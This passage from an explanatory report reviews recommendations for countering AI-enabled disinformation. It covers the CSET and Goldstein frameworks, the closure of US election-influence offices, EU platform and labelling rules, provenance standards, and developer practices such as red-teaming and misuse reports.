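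The operators' intent is uncertain too. Hybrid CoE concedes that it is difficult to prove that the Pravda network's official strategy is to manipulate training data. The network could equally be publishing so much to influence search engines or to impress whoever pays for the sites. Even if it did not set out to exploit data voids, they would still give propagandists an opportunity. The risk is probably greatest in small languages and on local topics that few journalists cover.

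## What did the authors recommend, and what came of it?

The CSET team made nine recommendations, and five years later the results are mixed. AI companies now report publicly on propagandists who misuse their models, and the European Union requires large platforms to open their data to approved researchers. The team also wanted an early warning system in the United States, but the federal government has closed or cut most of the offices that could have run one.

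Two terms in the recommendations need explaining. Red-teaming means having people attack or misuse a system on purpose before others do. Digital provenance is verifiable information attached to a media file about who made or edited it, when and how. In their summary, the authors did not tie each recommendation to a stage of the RICHDATA kill chain, but most have a fairly clear target:

| Who must act | Recommendation | Likely target |
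| --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms | Share threat information and build a collective defense | Infrastructure, deployment and amplification |
| Platforms | Let vetted researchers audit recommender algorithms, and counter information bubbles | Amplification |
| Platforms and AI researchers | Use threat modeling and red-teaming early in product design | Content creation and trolling |
| AI researchers | Adopt publication principles that assume misuse | Content creation |
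| Governments and industry | Build an early warning system with democratic allies | Deployment |
| Governments and platforms | Limit threat actors' access to user data, set provenance standards and label chatbots | Reconnaissance, content creation and trolling |
| Congress | Examine firms that sell influence, and discourage candidates from using such AI tools | Every stage, since one firm can run a whole campaign |
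| Governments, platforms and civil society | Teach the public to recognize AI-enabled disinformation | Actualization |
| News media | Report on disinformation without amplifying it | Amplification |

### How the 2023 paper refined the approach

The list is unranked and includes little about what each measure would cost. In January 2023, Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser, Renée DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Sedova provided a way to compare such measures, but only for language models. They drew on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, two months before the CSET paper came out.

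Goldstein and colleagues treated the four steps of their kill chain (model, access, distribution and belief) as points where someone could intervene. Defenders can act at the first two points before a campaign begins. RICHDATA largely leaves out these two points because it starts with the operators' research.

They then put each measure through four tests:

- **Technical feasibility:** does the technology exist?
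- **Social feasibility:** could one organization act alone, would it want to, and does existing law allow it?
- **Downside risk:** could the measure lead to censorship, political abuse or bias?
- **Impact:** how much would it reduce the threat?

Nobody could delete all machine-written text from the internet, though doing so would have an enormous impact. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less.

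One of the stranger proposals shows how the tests work. A government or company might scatter subtly altered text, known as "radioactive data", across the web for future language models to absorb. Researchers at Meta had found that subtly altering as little as 1% of a model's training images left a detectable trace in the pictures it later produced. A single wealthy organization could do this without anyone's cooperation. But nobody knew whether it would work for text, since a short post leaves little room for a hidden pattern, and secretly planting altered text across the web raises ethical problems.

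Another proposal, making models more truthful, could backfire. Propagandists often build on a kernel of truth, and a model that rarely made factual mistakes might make their messages more persuasive.

The researchers deliberately endorsed none of the measures and concluded that no single one would solve the problem. The lack of a recommendation makes the framework less useful to a legislator who has to choose. But the test of social feasibility predicted much of what followed, because measures that one company could take alone have generally advanced further than those that needed rivals or political opponents to cooperate.

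### The American early warning system

The CSET team asked the federal government to expand its cooperation with companies, states, local officials and allies so that they would all share one picture of current disinformation campaigns. The United States had a fair amount of this cooperation by the 2024 election. In every federal election cycle since 2018, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had set up a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

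The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the US intelligence community, published regular notices about foreign operations, including one about a Russian video that purported to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, the center's openness helped officials of both parties debunk the video quickly.

Most of this system no longer exists. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut down in December 2024 because Congress did not extend its mandate, according to The Japan Times. The department moved the work to a new office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, NBC Connecticut reported.

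In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that other intelligence offices would take over the functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. By law the center can't formally close until 2028, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told Newsday that she was ending it "in all but name". Just Security called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference.

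CISA still exists but has withdrawn from much of its election work. The *Times* expected it to be largely absent on election day in November 2026. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, write that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut its funding by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, cites sources who said in October that cooperation between the federal government, states and industry was weakening.

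In September 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military's cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense, as DiMolfetta reported in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (2026). The order may help against operators abroad, but these agencies probably can't replace CISA's regular contact with local election offices.

Some states have begun to build their own networks. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes election officials who distrust federal directives but fear a criminal investigation if they ignore them. An early warning system depends on officials reporting what they see, so this loss of trust may be harder to repair than the loss of staff.

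### Did the federal offices suppress lawful speech?

The officials who closed these offices said the offices had censored Americans. Gabbard's office, ODNI, accused the previous administration of using the Foreign Malign Influence Center and its predecessors to justify suppressing speech. Its main example was the *New York Post*'s October 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop. According to ODNI, the center's predecessor coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses shortly before Twitter removed the story.

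Rubio made a similar charge against the State Department's office. Representative Brian Mast called the office's predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). NCLA (2025), a legal group representing media outlets that sued the State Department, said its clients were still suffering from "blacklisting and demonetization" that the department had promoted.

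Just Security replied that the Foreign Malign Influence Center never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe. It also noted that the center had publicized Iran's efforts to undermine Donald Trump, which counts against the charge of partisanship. This is a good defense of the center's work in 2024, but it doesn't address the laptop story. ODNI's case also has a gap, because it wrote only that the relationship with the companies "may have been used" against Americans and did not claim that officials had asked Twitter to remove the story.

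The objection has some force whatever happened in 2020. A company that wants the government's goodwill may treat a friendly tip as an order, and the public can't judge a private exchange. Citizens also sincerely repeat foreign claims, so a warning about a foreign campaign can easily affect lawful domestic speech. These are reasons to restrict what officials may say to platforms, or to make them publish it. But they don't count much against public notices like the one about the Pennsylvania video, which gave voters more information without removing any content.

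ODNI also called the center redundant because other intelligence offices already monitored foreign influence, which Brooking disputed. The expected savings were at least $7 million a year, about 1% of what Gabbard hoped to save across her office.

Many of the nine recommendations avoid this dispute. The 2022 CSET article warned that direct regulation of social media algorithms could face serious constitutional hurdles. It suggested laws that take no position on what people say, such as those requiring bot labels, stronger data privacy and more transparent algorithms, so no official would have to decide whether a claim is true.

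### What platforms have to do in Europe

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating platforms. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to large platforms since 2023, requires them to assess each year how their services contribute to risks such as information manipulation and coordinated fake accounts. They must also give vetted researchers data for independent audits, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). This is close to what the CSET team wanted for recommender algorithms. In October 2025, members of the U.S. Congress were still writing to platforms to ask how many bots they had.

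Opening data to researchers can conflict with the recommendation to keep user data from threat actors. Goldstein and colleagues warned that badly designed privacy rules could hinder investigators more than those running the campaigns. Vetting researchers is a sensible compromise, and the 2022 CSET article similarly proposed requiring data brokers to check who was buying their records.

Such limits would make reconnaissance harder for a company like GoLaxy, whose leaked documents show profiles of over 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders, according to Axios. The limits would have done less to hinder the Turkish firm that targeted Malaysian voters, because it used census data and voter records.

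The collective defense has been harder to build. Sedova's team wanted every platform, "regardless of size", to find and report campaigns, but small ones often can't. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web Annex 5* (2023) found that federated networks such as Mastodon, in which many independently run servers exchange posts, had few, if any, of the detection and moderation capabilities that Facebook and Twitter had developed. A campaign that a large platform removes can therefore continue on a small one.

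Investigators also lack a common place to record what they find. Security teams routinely exchange machine-readable descriptions of hacking attacks, but *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* found in 2025 that no specialized repository existed for disinformation. Its authors built an open-source framework to fill the gap.

The 2023 paper added AI companies to this defense. Goldstein and colleagues proposed that a company store its model's output, so that a platform could ask whether the model had generated a suspicious post. If it had, the company could look up what else the same customer had generated and help the platform find the remaining accounts. An operator could defeat exact matching by changing a few words, and the method would miss messages on encrypted services such as WhatsApp. Still, only two companies need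 to cooperate at a time, which makes the method more practical than an industry-wide standard.

### Labels and provenance

The EU's AI Act requires clear labels on AI-generated content, which goes beyond the CSET team's proposal to label chatbots. But propagandists can ignore such rules. The operators who used Claude to impersonate an Iranian activist, for example, were unlikely to tell his contacts that a machine was writing. The Regulatory Review adds that legislators designed existing bot-disclosure rules for crude spam bots, and that newer systems can evade detection.

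Detection software is a poor substitute. Goldstein and colleagues found that it did not work on texts as short as a typical social media post and was likely to get worse as models improved. Platforms could require proof that a human is posting, but a troll farm can buy SIM cards or pay someone to pass a video test, and an account that passed might even seem more credible.

Digital provenance relies on honest publishers proving where their material came from, rather than on anyone catching dishonest ones. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology companies and publishers, developed a standard in which a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file. A browser or platform can then show the record to readers, who may learn over time to distrust files without one.

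Provenance records could work fairly well for photographs and video. They do much less for text, because anyone can copy the words out of a file and leave the record behind. Engineers would have to change the internet's basic protocols to fix that. The GPT-3 team saw the most immediate danger in text, so provenance addresses only part of the threat that Sedova and her colleagues described. A record that names the author also creates a privacy risk, since the author may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

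Labels are still worth having. With them, ordinary users know when they are talking to a company's chatbot, and platforms have a reason to remove an unlabeled bot without judging the views it posts. Their effect on readers is less predictable. In one experiment that Goldstein and colleagues cite, people trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles just as much when told that AI had written all of them, but when told that AI had written only some, they distrusted the ones they believed were AI-written.

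### What AI developers can control

Red-teaming before release is now normal practice at the largest AI companies, and a developer can do it without waiting for anyone else. Even so, firms hired to spread propaganda used commercial models to write thousands of articles, and the AI companies caught them afterwards by monitoring their accounts. The resulting misuse reports are among the more useful developments since 2021, partly because they describe operations that platforms might never have connected to an AI model. However, each company decides whether to publish these reports and what to disclose.

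Publication norms have been harder to establish. The CSET team told AI researchers to assume that disinformation operators would misuse anything the researchers released openly. OpenAI had already delayed the full release of GPT-2 and limited GPT-3 to a paid service, and critics objected both times because openness was the field's long-standing custom. By 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 were working on shared guidelines for access to language models. That year, a researcher trained a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and let it post there more than 30,000 times in three days. Other researchers condemned him in an open letter but had no way to stop him.

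Goldstein and colleagues called access restrictions a collective action problem. Careful vetting drives away paying customers, and a propagandist rejected by one company can go to another. OpenAI at first asked users to explain what they wanted GPT-3 for, then switched to a faster automated sign-up.

Models that anyone can download make the problem worse. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* found that a user with minimal expertise can strip the safety training from a powerful open model, and that current governance is no meaningful barrier. Restricting the best commercial models may still hinder propagandists while open models lag behind. But GPT-3 could already write convincing short posts in 2021, so losing access to the best models probably matters little to a campaign that mainly needs tweets. It may matter more for long, personal conversations, where a better model has more chances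 to persuade.

### Influence firms, newsrooms and the public

The CSET team asked Congress to examine how firms that sell influence use AI. Investigators have since learned more about the market. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese companies that monitor and manage public opinion, mostly within China, and finds that some of these companies increasingly work on Western social media.

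US enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act weakened in 2025. The act requires people who do political work for foreign clients to disclose it, so it is one of the few American laws that could expose such firms. In the same memo that ended the FBI task force, Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. FARA.us reports that the administration later revived enforcement.

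The advice to journalists has become more urgent. PISM's *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* describes an operation called Overload, in which propagandists try to overwhelm and confuse editors, fact-checkers and researchers by sending them large numbers of fake emails, posts and videos, often with copied logos and AI-generated voices of experts. An editor who debunks an obscure fake may give it its first real audience, but ignoring one that has already spread leaves the public without a correction. Applying threat modeling to their own sources, as the team suggested, would help newsrooms decide, since an editor would first ask who had sent the material and how many people had seen it. This approach might also have exposed the journalists invented by the Iranian operation.

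The CSET authors considered public education the ultimate line of defense, but it could do harm if teachers handle it badly. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that media literacy lessons help people distinguish real news from false. Some lessons, though, teach students to look for repetitive posts and accounts with no personal details, which AI can easily avoid. If teachers instead emphasize that any account might be a bot, people may dismiss arguments they dislike as fake. Politicians can exploit the same suspicion by calling a genuine recording a deepfake, a problem the 2022 CSET article calls the "liar's dividend".

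It is better to teach people to check claims and sources, which works whether a person or a machine wrote the message. This helps less when the only deception is about who is behind the message, as with the Houston protests.
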